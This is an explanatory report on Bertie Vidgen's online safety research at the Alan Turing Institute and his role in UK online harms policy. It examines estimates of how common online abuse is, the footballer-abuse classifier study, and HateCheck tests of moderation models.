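# Bertie Vidgen's online safety work at the Alan Turing Institute and his part in UK online harms policy

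## Who is Bertie Vidgen, and what did the Turing's online safety team do?

Bertie Vidgen is a researcher who studied online hate at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. He led its online safety team while Parliament was preparing the Online Safety Act, which requires social media companies and search services to deal with illegal and harmful content. His team tried to measure online abuse, which is hostile content, such as insults, threats and harassment, aimed at a person or group. It also built software to detect abuse and advised Parliament and Ofcom, the communications regulator that now enforces the Act.

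Measuring online harms mattered because ministers were legislating without agreed figures. In 2021 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which was responsible for the Bill, was still paying a research agency to find out whether the harms could be measured. Revealing Reality's *Online Harms Feasibility Study* (2021) covered four kinds of harm that had no established method of measurement, including online abuse. The Turing, a national institute, could offer the department its own estimates and detection models.

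### The legislation

Nearly six years passed between the first proposal and the first duties:

- **April 2019:** the government published its Online Harms White Paper, which proposed that platforms should owe their users a statutory duty of care.
- **May 2021:** ministers presented a draft Online Safety Bill to both Houses. A joint committee of MPs and peers examined it that autumn, and the government replied in March 2022.
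- **October 2023:** the Bill received Royal Assent and became the Online Safety Act.
- **March 2025:** the first duties came into force.

Much of the argument over the Bill concerned "legal but harmful" content, such as posts that promote eating disorders. The law firm Wiggin (2021) explained that the draft Bill's provisions on such content applied to "category 1" platforms where the provider had reasonable grounds to believe that the content carried a material risk of harm. Whether the law should cover this material at all for adult users became a central dispute. Revealing Reality placed online abuse in the legal but harmful category, so the outcome would decide how far the Act covered the material that Vidgen's team studied.

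### From Oxford to the Turing

Vidgen studied politics before moving into online safety. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Bertram Vidgen*, he took a first degree in history and politics at Warwick and a master's in ideology and discourse analysis at Essex, then was a doctoral student at Oxford from October 2015 to June 2019. His doctorate was on online hate, which is abuse directed at people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality. He used machine learning and statistical models to study Islamophobic hate speech among people who followed UK political parties on Twitter, including how it differed between mainstream and far-right parties and how it rose and fell over time.

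At the Turing he joined the public policy programme, whose director, Helen Margetts, had run the Oxford Internet Institute until 2018. He became lead researcher on its project "Hate Speech: Measures and Counter-measures". The project produced a public list of datasets for other researchers to use. In a written submission to a House of Lords committee, *The Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme*, Vidgen and Margetts described the project's research on tweets sent to MPs during the 2017 general election. MPs faced a constant low level of abuse, with short bursts in which large numbers of accounts attacked at once. Most of the abuse sent to the Conservative MP Nadine Dorries arrived in such bursts.

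The submission also drew on a review of how much online abuse there is in the UK, which was then in progress and was published in November 2019. The review relies on the distinction between prevalence, the share of all content that is abusive, and exposure, the share of people who say they have seen or received abuse. Vidgen and Margetts told the Lords that prevalence is low and exposure high, which they called "somewhat counterintuitive".

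Suppose that one post in a thousand is abusive and that abuse is spread evenly. Someone who reads 1,000 posts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one abusive post (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and after 5,000 posts the chance is above 99%. A platform can therefore truthfully report that 99.9% of its content is free of abuse even though nearly all of its regular users have seen some.

Abuse is spread unevenly, as the bursts of abuse against MPs show, and a low average can hide a great deal. Andy Burrows of the children's charity NSPCC made this point to MPs in the Petitions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021). He cited Facebook's own figure of 0.14% to 0.15% for hateful and bullying content, and said such global figures are "pretty meaningless" for a child under sustained attack. He called the figure a share of posts, but Facebook defines prevalence as a share of content views.

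Exposure figures have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the question asked. *Tracking experiences of online harms and attitudes towards online safety interventions* (Enock, Johansson and colleagues, 2023), a Turing survey of 4,012 people in Great Britain, found that 66% had witnessed harmful content online and 29% had received it directly. But the 66% is not an estimate of how many people have seen abuse, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as harmful and the examples they were given included false information and violence. The question also covered any time in the past.

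### Three workstreams

By September 2021 Vidgen was leading the online safety team, with money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder. A year later, The Alan Turing Institute (2022) told Ofcom that the team worked on machine learning to flag and rate toxic content, an Online Harms Observatory, and policymaking for online safety.

The machine-learning work centred on classifiers, which are models that sort posts into categories such as abusive and not abusive. People label a large set of example posts, and the model learns which features go with which label, then labels new posts itself. The team called its approach "data-centric", meaning that it tried to improve the labelled examples rather than the algorithm. One way to do this is to write posts designed to fool the model, label them correctly and retrain the model on the ones it got wrong.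 Vidgen co-owned the hate speech task on Dynabench, a research platform built around this technique, and Facebook's AI research arm paid for the task.

Abusive language is hard for classifiers to detect. Vidgen and Margetts pointed to irony, hostility that emerges only over a long thread, and users who swap letters for digits to avoid detection. Far-right users have also turned ordinary words into code, such as "Skype" for Jewish people. Vidgen told the Petitions Committee that classifiers miss abuse, take down legitimate speech and carry biases. He argued for using them anyway because of the scale of the task. Human reviewers, he said, are inconsistent and harmed by the work, and a hundred of them working overtime cannot keep up when abuse surges after a terrorist attack.

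He also described a problem that more computing power does not solve. The same racial slur means different things depending on who uses it, so a model given the speaker's race would classify it more accurately. Vidgen thought platforms should not build a model that infers race. Someone also has to decide what counts as hate before a classifier can find it. Any count of abuse that relies on a classifier depends on that decision, which is why definitions matter so much in the team's later studies.

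The Observatory was meant to map the scope, prevalence and impact of harmful content and activity. The idea resembles a recommendation in the 2019 review. *New policy briefing examines the amount of online abuse in the UK* (Wood, 2019) reported that the review called for a new platform to monitor the prevalence of abuse in real time. By September 2021, Vidgen was leading the Observatory and DCMS was paying part of its costs.

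It is harder to establish what the Observatory published under its own name. The Institute's 2022 description states the Observatory's purpose but mentions no reports. The survey by Enock and colleagues did the kind of mapping the Observatory was meant to do, but its funding note lists two research councils and not DCMS, so it is safer to attribute the survey to the wider team.

In their policy work, team members answered consultations, gave evidence and took commissions. One commission was Ofcom's report *Understanding Online Hate*, which Vidgen and Margetts wrote with Emily Burden, a doctoral student who had earlier labelled posts for a Turing hate speech project (University of Southampton, *Web Science Doctoral Student co-authors Ofcom report*, 2021). Ofcom wanted the report for its video-sharing platform rules, which derived from EU law and applied until 25 July 2025.

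### The roles he declared

Vidgen appeared before the Petitions Committee on 16 November 2021, in its inquiry into online abuse. He said he led the Turing's online safety team, where he also worked on the Observatory, and had co-founded Rewire, a start-up building AI for online safety. He said he also advised the Online Safety Data Initiative, a DCMS project, and was a special adviser to the parliamentary committee scrutinising the draft Bill. He added that some of his collaborators worked for technology companies, but that all of this was open research with open data.

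He had made a fuller declaration two months earlier to the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill. The committee's minutes show that it appointed him on 23 September 2021, alongside Jacqueline Hughes, a former director of content policy at Ofcom, and Charles Kriel, a film-maker working on disinformation. Vidgen told the committee that he was Rewire's chief executive, that Ofcom had funded research by his team, and that Facebook and Google had paid for the creation of public datasets. He was paid for his advisory work through his own company, Vidgen Consulting Limited.

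Together, these interests involved nearly every party to the Bill. DCMS had drafted it and was also funding the Data Initiative and part of the Observatory. Ofcom stood to gain new powers over companies including Facebook and Google. All four sent written evidence to the committee that Vidgen was advising. Rewire was selling the kind of tool that regulated platforms might need. DSIT's *Data landscape review report 2024 to 2025* (2026), published after the department took over online safety, describes the Act as a key driver for the UK firms that sell such technology.

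Vidgen publicly disclosed these ties, which could bias him in different directions. A researcher with Facebook funding might go easy on platforms, while the head of a detection company has reason to want them under pressure. Nothing in the record shows that either interest changed his advice, but some of his claims warrant more caution than others. When he told MPs that platforms wanting to monitor content proactively "just do not have an alternative" to AI, he was describing his own company's market. His argument from the volume of content is a good one, but it needs independent support. In the same session he said that moderation added to a badly designed platform was like a sticking plaster, and that almost nobody serious wanted a system run by AI alone. Those remarks warrant less caution because they did not obviously help his business.

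### The Online Safety Data Initiative

The Data Initiative responded to a complaint from companies building detection tools, which had told the government that their biggest obstacle was getting harmful content to test the tools on. According to the Online Safety Data Initiative's *New industry consortium launches to transform access to online harms data* (2021), the project had £2.4 million to find out why such data was hard to obtain and to try remedies. The AI company Faculty and the consultancy PUBLIC ran it with a trade association for safety technology firms. The Safety Tech Network's *Online Safety Data Initiative* gives the project's planned length as 15 months.

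Vidgen's exact role in the project is unclear. He told the Petitions Committee that he advised it and the Joint Committee that he had worked on it. The Online Safety Data Initiative (2021) listed the ten members of its expert group, and he was not among them, so he must have advised in some other capacity.

The project produced prototypes. PUBLIC's *Online Safety Data Initiative* (2021) describes more than 80 interviews, then work on a shared taxonomy of online harms and a test suite that would run companies' models on a labelled dataset, starting with suicide and self-harm content. PUBLIC also wrote two internal reports for DCMS on the barriers to sharing data.

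Those barriers largely remain. DSIT's review found that access to data was still a persistent challenge, with "little change over the past two years". Platforms were still unwilling to share data, good datasets were still expensive, and privacy law still limited what firms could pool. The evidence is thin, at 13 interviews and nine survey responses. PUBLIC, which did the research, was a contractor on the original project, though this is less troubling because the findings are unflattering. The review is a study of the market, not an evaluation of the Initiative, so it cannot show what would have happened without the project. Separately, large language models have made firms less dependent on big collections of real posts for some uses.

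### After the Turing

Vidgen handed over the online safety team some time between November 2021, when he told MPs that he led it, and March 2023, when Enock and colleagues gave Jonathan Bright's title as Head of Online Safety. The Alan Turing Institute's profile *Bertie Vidgen* lists his post there as a past affiliation but gives no dates. Bright had come from the Oxford Internet Institute, like Vidgen and Margetts before him.

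ActiveFence (2023), a larger firm that supplies moderation tools to platforms, announced on 8 March 2023 that it had bought Rewire, the company Vidgen founded in 2021 with Paul Röttger, another Oxford and Turing researcher. The sale came seven months before the Bill became law. Vidgen has since moved from testing what people post to testing what AI models produce, and in 2024 he was first author of the paper that introduced an AI safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

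## How much online abuse is there in the UK?

Estimates of online abuse vary widely depending on whether researchers count crimes, posts or people. Vidgen, Margetts and Alex Harris reviewed all three kinds of evidence in *How much online abuse is there?*, which the Turing published on 27 November 2019. They used crime statistics, platforms' reports of removed content, academic and think-tank studies of abuse in collections of posts, and public surveys. According to the Turing's announcement, they found "considerable shortfalls" in existing monitoring practices.

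The estimates in the table are interim. Vidgen and Margetts gave them to the Lords before finishing the review, and the published briefing may have revised them.

| Evidence | Interim estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Police records, England and Wales, 2017/18 | 1,605 | Online hate crimes |
| Online harassment offences | About 1 per 1,000 people | Offences |
| Crime survey data, Scotland | About 1% | People who have experienced online harassment |
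| Removals by mainstream platforms | About 0.000001% | Content serious enough to take down |
| Academic and think-tank studies | Typically under 0.1% | Abusive content |
| The same, in some niche online spaces | 5–8% | Abusive content |
| Public surveys | 30–40% | People who have seen abuse |
| Public surveys | 10–20% | People who have received abuse |

Police records are the narrowest measure because they include an incident only if somebody reports it and an officer records it as both a hate crime and an online one. The 1,605 recorded crimes are about one for every 37,000 people in England and Wales. Surveys also include victims who never went to the police, which probably helps explain why the Scottish figure for harassment is ten times the estimated rate of offences.

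Most of the academic studies looked for hate speech, and Vidgen and Margetts noted a lack of research on other abuse, such as harassment. Someone who has received many personal insults will report abuse in a survey, but a study of hate speech may count none of those messages.

Later studies give mixed support to the academic estimates. *Introducing an Abusive Language Classification Framework for Telegram* (2021) used a classifier on German channels that earlier researchers had identified as hateful, and found that 5.3% of messages were abusive, at the low end of the range for niche spaces. But *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated that 4.44% of comments on Reddit, a mainstream platform, break widely shared norms, including those against misogyny, threats and hate speech. That is more than 40 times the ceiling that Vidgen and Margetts thought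 typical, even though it covers only comments that moderators had left up. The Reddit study used a broad definition and looked at comments alone, so it does not refute the lower figure, but "typically under 0.1%" clearly depends a great deal on how the researcher defines abuse.

Surveys have the same problem with definitions. *Rapid Evidence Review on Harassment and Censorship*, written for the government, found that many surveys leave respondents to decide what harassment means, while others merge it with intimidation or abuse. The law firm Wiggin (2019), summarising another government review, reported that estimates of trolling vary widely with the definition and with the age, gender and location of the people studied.

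### Removals are not prevalence

The lowest estimate in the table, for platform removals, does not match the evidence given for it. Vidgen and Margetts cited Facebook's removal of 4 million pieces of content for hate speech in the first quarter of 2019 and its 2013 report that users made 4.75 billion posts a day. At that rate, users would make about 430 billion posts in a quarter, and 4 million is roughly 0.001% of them.

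They argued that the right comparison was with everything Facebook hosted, since it could remove old posts as well as new ones. Ten years of posting at the same rate gives about 17 trillion posts, and the share falls to about 0.00002%. The Facebook example cannot produce Vidgen and Margetts's figure of 0.000001%, which would take 400 trillion posts, or some 230 years of Facebook at its 2013 pace. They offered Facebook only as an example, so they may have had other data in mind.

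The broader point holds, because 0.001% is still tiny. The larger denominator is questionable anyway, because using it means comparing three months of removals with a decade of posts, although Facebook had been removing content for years. Even the quarterly figure relies on a six-year-old count of posts.

Even when calculated correctly, removal figures do not measure how common abuse is. If a platform hosts 1,000 abusive posts and finds 100, it reports 100 removals. If it then doubles its moderation staff and finds 200, its removals double while the amount of abuse stays the same. Vidgen and Margetts wrote that most companies still relied on human moderators who reviewed only what users had reported, so removals also depended on how willing users were to report abuse. Each platform also removes what its own rules forbid, which may be more or less than a researcher would call abuse.

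The figures are also hard to compare. Of the nine most popular social media platforms in the United States in 2019, only Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Reddit published statistics on the hate speech and bullying they removed. They did so voluntarily, used different categories, and gave worldwide figures rather than UK ones.

Facebook later published a measure that it does call prevalence, a share of views rather than posts. An abusive post counts towards it according to how often it is viewed, which can be millions of times if it goes viral or not at all if nobody opens it. The 0.14% to 0.15% that Andy Burrows gave the Petitions Committee came from this measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* likewise describes Facebook's figure for hate speech, about 0.1%, as a share of content views. The Alan Turing Institute had pointed out the distinction between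 views and posts in its advice to Ofcom on video-sharing platforms, and called Facebook's name for the measure "somewhat confusing".

Facebook's prevalence figure is about 150 times the 0.001% figure for removals. The two are compatible because the removals figure leaves out abuse that moderators missed, while the prevalence figure is based on views and so gives extra weight to abuse that spread. The Institute preferred views, reasoning that hate does harm when it reaches an audience, and urged Ofcom to press platforms for data on them. That is sensible advice for a regulator concerned with harm, though an average share of views doesn't show how unevenly people see abuse.

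### How rare content reaches many people

Someone who sees 100 posts a day will see 36,500 in a year. One hundred a day is a modest assumption, since Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) found that UK adults spend an average of four and a half hours online each day. If a proportion *p* of posts is abusive and the abuse is spread at random, the chance of seeing at least one abusive post in the year is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁶⁵⁰⁰.

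If 0.001% of posts are abusive, someone who sees 100 posts a day has about a 31% chance of seeing at least one abusive post in a year. At 0.1%, that person can expect to see 36 or 37. At 0.000001%, the figure that the Lords received for removals, only about one person in 2,700 would see any.

The calculation also works in reverse. If 30–40% of people saw abuse over a year and abuse were spread at random, its prevalence would be between 0.001% and 0.0014%. That is close to the share Facebook removed in a quarter and far below 0.1%. If the true figure were near 0.1%, almost everybody should have seen abuse, yet most people in the surveys that Vidgen and Margetts reviewed did not report any. Some had surely forgotten it or scrolled past without noticing, but the most likely explanation is that abuse is not spread at random.

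Suppose that everyone on a platform reads about 100 posts a day. One user in 20 uses a part of the platform where 2% of posts are abusive, and so sees about two abusive posts a day, while the other 95% never see any. Average prevalence is then 0.1%, and exposure is 5%. If the same amount of abuse were spread evenly across users, prevalence would still be 0.1%, but nearly everyone would eventually see some. Neither prevalence nor exposure can therefore be calculated from the other without knowing who sees what.

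Online abuse is concentrated in niche spaces, around events such as terrorist attacks, and on particular people. Ofcom's *Tracking abuse on Twitter against football players* (2022) reported that seven in ten Premier League players had been targets, a pattern that a platform-wide average would hide. Recommendation systems can spread abuse beyond the places where it starts. *New film highlights ESRC research on online harms*, from the national research funder UKRI, describes people as naturally drawn to negative or polarising content, a tendency that algorithms built to maximise engagement can amplify.

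### What people say they have seen

Vidgen and Margetts tested for this unevenness themselves, using unpublished data from the 2019 Oxford Internet Survey, a long-running academic study with a random national sample of 2,000 people. They found that 27% of respondents had seen "cruel or hateful comments or images" online and 10% had received obscene or abusive emails. The 27% figure is below the 30–40% they had estimated from surveys in general. The sample includes people who do not use the internet, which may have lowered the figure.

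Of those aged 18 to 30, 41.2% had seen cruel or hateful content, compared with 7.4% of those aged 76 and over. The age gap for abusive emails was much smaller, at 13.1% against 6.8%. Black respondents had experienced far more of both than white respondents, with Asian respondents in between. Exposure to hateful content also rose with internet use, as expected from the arithmetic above, from 5.2% of people who went online less than once a week to 38.9% of those who were online constantly. But 21.5% of the least frequent users had received abusive emails, a higher share than in any other group that Vidgen and Margetts cited, though there may have been too few of these users for that to mean much.

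Two later surveys give far higher totals. They are the Turing's own, by Enock and colleagues, and Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026), for which YouGov questioned adults in February that year.

| | Oxford Internet Survey | Enock and colleagues | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2019 | November–December 2022 | February 2026 |
| Sample | 2,000 | 4,012 | 4,443 |
| What people had seen | Cruel or hateful comments or images | Content they considered harmful | Hateful content |
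| Period | None stated | Any time in the past | Previous 12 months |
| All respondents | 27% | 66% | 77% of internet users |
| Youngest group | 41% (18–30) | 85% (18–24) | 90% (18–24) |

The totals do not show that abuse tripled in seven years, because the Turing's 66% includes people who had seen harmful content but no abuse. Ofcom asked about a narrower subject over a shorter period and still got a higher figure, which is harder to dismiss, so some of the rise may be real. But Ofcom also asked about many specific targets of hate, and a list of examples can remind people of incidents that one general question would not.

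The closest earlier comparison is *Adult Online Hate, Harassment and Abuse* (Livingstone and Davidson, 2019), a review for the UK Council for Internet Safety, which reported that close to half of adult internet users had seen hateful content in the past year. Ofcom's 77% suggests an increase, though the figures come from different surveys with different wording. The figure was lower still, at one in three, when Ofcom asked users of video-sharing services about the previous three months (*One in three video-sharing users find hate speech*, 2021).

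How often people see abuse is more informative than whether they have ever seen it. In the 2026 survey, 58% said they had seen hate every week. At Facebook's rate of 0.14%, someone who views 100 posts a day would see about one abusive post a week, so the two results are at least compatible. Enock and colleagues offered respondents only vague answers, such as "many times" and "very rarely". They found that 23% had witnessed harmful content many times, but they describe this figure in one place as a share of those who had witnessed any and in another as a share of all respondents.

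Although the totals differ, the survey results are mostly consistent on who is affected. Enock and colleagues found that 76% of Black respondents had witnessed harmful content, compared with 70% of Asian and 65% of white respondents, and that 39%, 32% and 28% respectively had received it directly. Only 90 respondents were Black, which gives a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points for that group, and the researchers warned against firm conclusions. Ofcom's later results point in the same direction, with 85% of people from minority ethnic groups and 90% of LGBTQ+ adults having encountered hate. The most common kinds were hate towards asylum seekers, encountered by 65% of adults, and hate towards people born outside the UK, encountered by 61%.

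The Oxford data showed little difference between men and women, but Vidgen and Margetts advised caution because other research had found gender to be crucial. Both findings turn out to be right, because people can see abuse without being its target. The Alan Turing Institute's *Three in four women not comfortable expressing political opinions online* reported on a later survey in which men and women saw harmful content almost equally often, but women were more often the direct targets of several kinds, including misogyny and cyberstalking. Ofcom's totals for men and women were also nearly equal, at 76% and 78%, although more women than men had seen sexist content.

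Later estimates of how many people receive abuse are also higher than the interim review's 10–20%. Stephen Kinsella of the campaign group Clean up the Internet told the Petitions Committee about an Opinium poll in which a quarter of social media users had received abuse. Enock and colleagues found that 29% of people had directly received harmful content, though they used a wider definition.

They also asked what should be done about harmful content, and 79% of respondents supported banning or suspending users who create it, while 72% supported large fines for platforms that fail to deal with it. Fewer than 1% thought platforms should do nothing. Support for bans was weakest among those aged 18 to 24, who saw the most harm. In that group 69% were in favour, compared with 88% of those aged 65 to 74. The answers were useful to ministers who wanted evidence of public backing for the Bill, but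 were little help in drafting it because each respondent was endorsing action against whatever they considered harmful.

None of these surveys measures how much harm the abuse caused. Revealing Reality criticised most research on online harms for counting things that could cause harm, such as abusive content, without establishing whether they did, or how badly. Vidgen and Margetts recognised that many of the people they counted as exposed to abuse might have seen one abusive post among thousands. They added that even limited experience of abuse can seriously affect someone's wellbeing, so the problem may not be small even if the count is low.

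### The three recommendations

The review recommended a yearly representative survey dedicated to people's experience of online abuse, a platform to monitor its prevalence in real time, and a single bulletin of government statistics on illegal online abuse.

Ofcom has largely provided the survey, though it covers online harm in general. It was already asking about this before the review came out. *Internet users' concerns about and experience of potential online harms* (2019) covered privacy and hacking as well as content and contact with other users. Ofcom's *Pilot Online Harms Survey 2020/21* then questioned 1,000 internet users a month for four months. A permanent tracker followed, and the *Online Experiences Tracker Wave 1 (Nov 2021) Technical Report* records 6,619 interviews for its first round. The tracker now runs twice a year with more than 7,000 people, according to Ofcom's *Experiences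 of using online services* (2024, last updated April 2026).

Ofcom's Online Experiences Tracker collects data more often than Vidgen and his colleagues asked for, but the series has breaks. Ofcom withdrew the third round of data after finding errors in the questionnaire that affected its measures of harmful content, and in 2025 it stopped surveying people aged 13 to 17. The tracker also draws respondents from an online panel, according to Ofcom's *Online Experiences Tracker Wave 5 (January) Technical Report*, whereas the Oxford survey used a random sample. The 2026 survey of hateful content is closer to the review's proposal because it covers only hate, but it would have to be repeated to show a trend.

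Progress on real-time monitoring is patchier. The Turing's own Online Harms Observatory had a similar purpose. HateLab, at Cardiff University, has used public research money to build systems that detect and classify harmful content at scale, and UKRI reports that organisations now use the resulting platform to spot emerging threats. The technology therefore exists, but alerting organisations to threats is different from publishing a national estimate of prevalence. Ofcom did commission a broad measurement from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism. The resulting report, *Hate of the Nation* (Davey, Guhl and Miller, 2023), covers plausibly hateful public messages collected from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The messages were from August 2022 only, and the report was published 15 months later.

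It is unclear whether the government ever produced the single bulletin. True Vision, the police website for reporting hate crime, publishes annual counts of the reports it receives, but these don't measure how much abuse happens online. They count reports made through the web, whether the hate happened online or in the street, and they include duplicates and incidents that were not crimes. Any resulting crimes enter the national crime statistics through the police force concerned.

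## How did the team count abuse of footballers, and how reliable was the count?

Vidgen's team counted abuse in tweets sent to Premier League footballers, in a study that Ofcom published on 2 August 2022. Vidgen was the lead author, and his co-authors were Yi-Ling Chung, Pica Johansson, Hannah Rose Kirk, Angus Williams, Scott Hale, Helen Margetts, Paul Röttger and Laila Sprejer. They collected 2.3 million tweets over five months and trained a classifier, which labelled 59,871 of them (2.6%) as abusive. People who read a random sample judged 3.5% of it to be abusive. The classifier's total is probably a little low, and about a third of the tweets it flagged were probably not abusive.

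The team started with a list of all Premier League players, including those in development squads and junior teams, and found 618 with authentic Twitter accounts. From 13 August 2021 to 24 January 2022 they collected tweets that tagged a player and direct replies to players' own tweets. They left out longer chains of replies because people in them are often no longer talking to the player, even though their tweets still tag him. They dropped tweets that had no text or were not in English.

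The team counted a tweet as abusive if it "threatens, insults, derogates, dehumanises, mocks or belittles a player". Sarcasm and excessive swearing could qualify, but criticism of a player's actions did not. Abuse and criticism are hard to distinguish in football. In one of the team's borderline examples, the writer tells a player to shut up and calls him a "dummy" and an "overrated diver", which could be an insult or a harsh opinion of his play.

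The Ofcom-commissioned report describes an earlier study of 6.1 million tweets from the previous season, which the research agency Signify carried out for the players' union. Signify used 500 keywords, phrases and emoji to select 16,000 posts for review, and found 1,781 instances of abuse. That is 0.03% of the tweets, and the share the Turing team found was nearly 90 times as high. A keyword search misses insults made of ordinary words, and Signify may also have defined abuse more narrowly.

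### Training the classifier

Two of the authors read 3,000 randomly chosen tweets and discarded 24 that were not in English or did not address a player. Of the remaining 2,976, they judged 1,696 positive, 804 neutral, 373 critical and 103 abusive. None contained a threat. The team kept these tweets out of the training data so that they could later check the classifier's labels against their own.

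A random sample is good for testing a classifier but inefficient for training one, because it contains so little abuse. The team therefore found half of the first 3,000 training tweets by searching for swear words, slurs and identity terms. They then ran three rounds of active learning, with 2,000 tweets in each. In each round, software selected tweets that the classifier scored with low confidence or that differed from its existing training data. People labelled these tweets, and the team retrained the classifier. A final round added 500 examples designed to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, such as abusive uses of emoji.

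Between three and five crowd workers labelled each tweet, and two of the authors reviewed the difficult cases, which made up nearly half of every round. Annotators often disagreed about which tweets were abusive. *DoDo Learning* (Williams, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which used overlapping data, reported an agreement score of 0.50 for the footballer tweets, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.67 for tweets sent to MPs, which a small group of more expert annotators labelled.

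### Which players received the abuse

The classifier found at least one abusive tweet for 418 of the 618 players, or 68%. Twelve players received half of all the abuse. Cristiano Ronaldo received the most, with 12,520 abusive tweets, followed by Harry Maguire with 8,954. But abuse made up only 2.2% of the tweets sent to Ronaldo, compared with 14.9% of those sent to Maguire.

The two worst days show the same difference between number and share. Players received the most abusive tweets in a day, 3,961, on 27 August 2021, when Ronaldo's transfer to Manchester United became public. So many people were tweeting that the abuse made up only 2.3% of the day's tweets, slightly below average. On 7 November, after Maguire apologised for the team's form, there were fewer abusive tweets (2,903), but they made up 10.6% of the total. Less famous players could also have one very bad day. Ciaran Clark of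 Newcastle received 78% of his abuse on the day he was sent off against Norwich.

Of the 44,907 accounts that sent any abuse, 82% sent only one abusive tweet, and those tweets made up more than 60% of the total. Banning only repeat offenders would therefore have left most of the abuse in place.

About 8.6% of the abusive tweets referred to a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality. This figure is less reliable than the others because the team did not train a classifier for it. They searched the flagged tweets for 114 identity terms and slurs, which misses attacks that use other words and counts some tweets that mention a group without attacking it. Of the 103 abusive tweets in the sample that the team read themselves, six were identity attacks. The team were surprised by the low number, given the racist abuse of England players after the Euro 2020 final, but noted that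 such attacks are likely to follow particular events and target particular players.

### Comparing the two counts

The 3.5% figure comes from a random sample, so its margin of error is easy to calculate:

1.96 × √(0.035 × 0.965 ÷ 2,976) ≈ 0.007

The margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2.8% to 4.1%. The classifier's 2.6% falls just outside it. A larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation for the gap. Williams and colleagues reported that people judged 181 of 5,500 randomly selected tweets to male players abusive (3.3%), with a margin of about half a percentage point.

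Classifier errors can also produce a gap. The share of tweets that a classifier flags equals the true share of abuse multiplied by recall and divided by precision. The flagged share falls when the classifier misses abuse (low recall) and rises when it flags harmless tweets (low precision). If recall were 60%, precision 80% and the true share 3.5%, the classifier would flag about 2.6% of tweets, which matches the gap in the study.

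The measured figures do not fit that explanation so neatly. The 2022 report shows precision and recall only as a curve, but Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024), in *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse*, gave figures for the footballer classifier of 65% precision and 64% recall. Applied to the 2,976 test tweets, they imply roughly these results:

| | Classifier flagged | Classifier did not flag | Total |
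|---|---|---|---|
| People judged abusive | 66 | 37 | 103 |
| People judged not abusive | 35 | 2,838 | 2,873 |
| Total | 101 | 2,875 | 2,976 |

The 35 false alarms almost cancel out the 37 misses, so the classifier would have flagged 3.4% of the sample, not 2.6%. But the test included only 103 abusive tweets, so precision and recall each have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A true abuse rate of 3.1%, precision of 69% and recall of 58% are all within their margins of error, and together they would result in the classifier flagging 2.6%. The most likely explanation is therefore that the sample contained slightly too much abuse and the classifier had more misses than false alarms.

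The same formula works well for the team's later study of women players. Their classifier flagged 0.9% of tweets, with 79% precision and 51% recall, which implies that about 1.3% were abusive. People who read a random sample found that 1.4% were.

At 65% precision, about 21,000 of the 59,871 flagged tweets were not abusive, and at 64% recall the classifier missed about 22,000 abusive tweets. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, but they still affect the counts for individual players. The finding that twelve players received half the abuse probably holds despite errors on this scale. The finding that 68% of players received at least one abusive tweet is weaker, because a single false alarm is enough to add a player to that group. In the test, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.2% of harmless tweets. If such errors were random, a player who received 100 harmless tweets would have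 a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, the errors are probably more common for harsh criticism than for praise.

### Why abuse is hard to detect

Vidgen had described many of the difficulties before the football study. Vidgen, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and frontiers in abusive content detection*, explained why systems that do well on research datasets can fail elsewhere. Besides the irony, altered spellings and long threads that he and Margetts also pointed to, it covered missing context and changes in language. Football offers mild examples:

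- **Spelling:** a user writes "1d1ot" for "idiot".
- **Irony:** "Another masterclass" is praise after a hat-trick and mockery after an own goal.
- **Context:** "YNWA" usually stands for Liverpool's anthem, "You'll Never Walk Alone", but some people use it to mean "You'll Never Walk Again".
- **Long texts:** a post can praise a striker for three paragraphs and end with "and then there's you", which is an insult only to someone who has read the rest.
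- **Language change:** a classifier trained before people began calling Maguire "Slabhead" would not know that the word refers to him.

In the football study, the team avoided some of these problems by using short tweets and leaving out long threads. They still lacked context, because they labelled each tweet without seeing the sender's earlier messages.

A classifier trained on abuse of one group can also perform worse on abuse of another. The footballer model scored 0.82 on a measure that averages performance on abusive and non-abusive tweets, compared with 0.70 for Perspective, Google's general-purpose moderation tool. The team warned that their specialist model might do badly on abuse of MPs. Williams and colleagues later found a similar drop: models trained on tweets to male and female footballers scored 0.65 on footballers and 0.58 on MPs. Adding as few as 125 labelled examples from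 a new group usually brought a clear improvement.

### From HateCheck to current classifiers

A single overall score does not show which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses 3,728 short test cases, grouped into 29 tests. The team wrote them after reviewing earlier research and interviewing staff at 16 non-governmental organisations. Some cases are hateful, while others are harmless sentences that look similar, such as a statement that quotes hate to condemn it. The classifier Perspective caught nearly all the plainly worded hate, but correctly classified only 16% of the statements quoting hate to condemn it and 4% of sentences saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Two research models missed more hate against women than against some other groups.

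Current language models do far better on these tests, though some still miss more hate against women than against other groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models and found that each averaged more than 95% accuracy across hateful and harmless cases. But when sentences were identical except for the group named, two of the models missed hate against women more often, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' explanations for these misses tended to describe the sentence as personal dislike of one woman. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

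*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that all five missed too much implicit hate, which avoids slurs and group names, and wrongly flagged too many posts that argued against hate.

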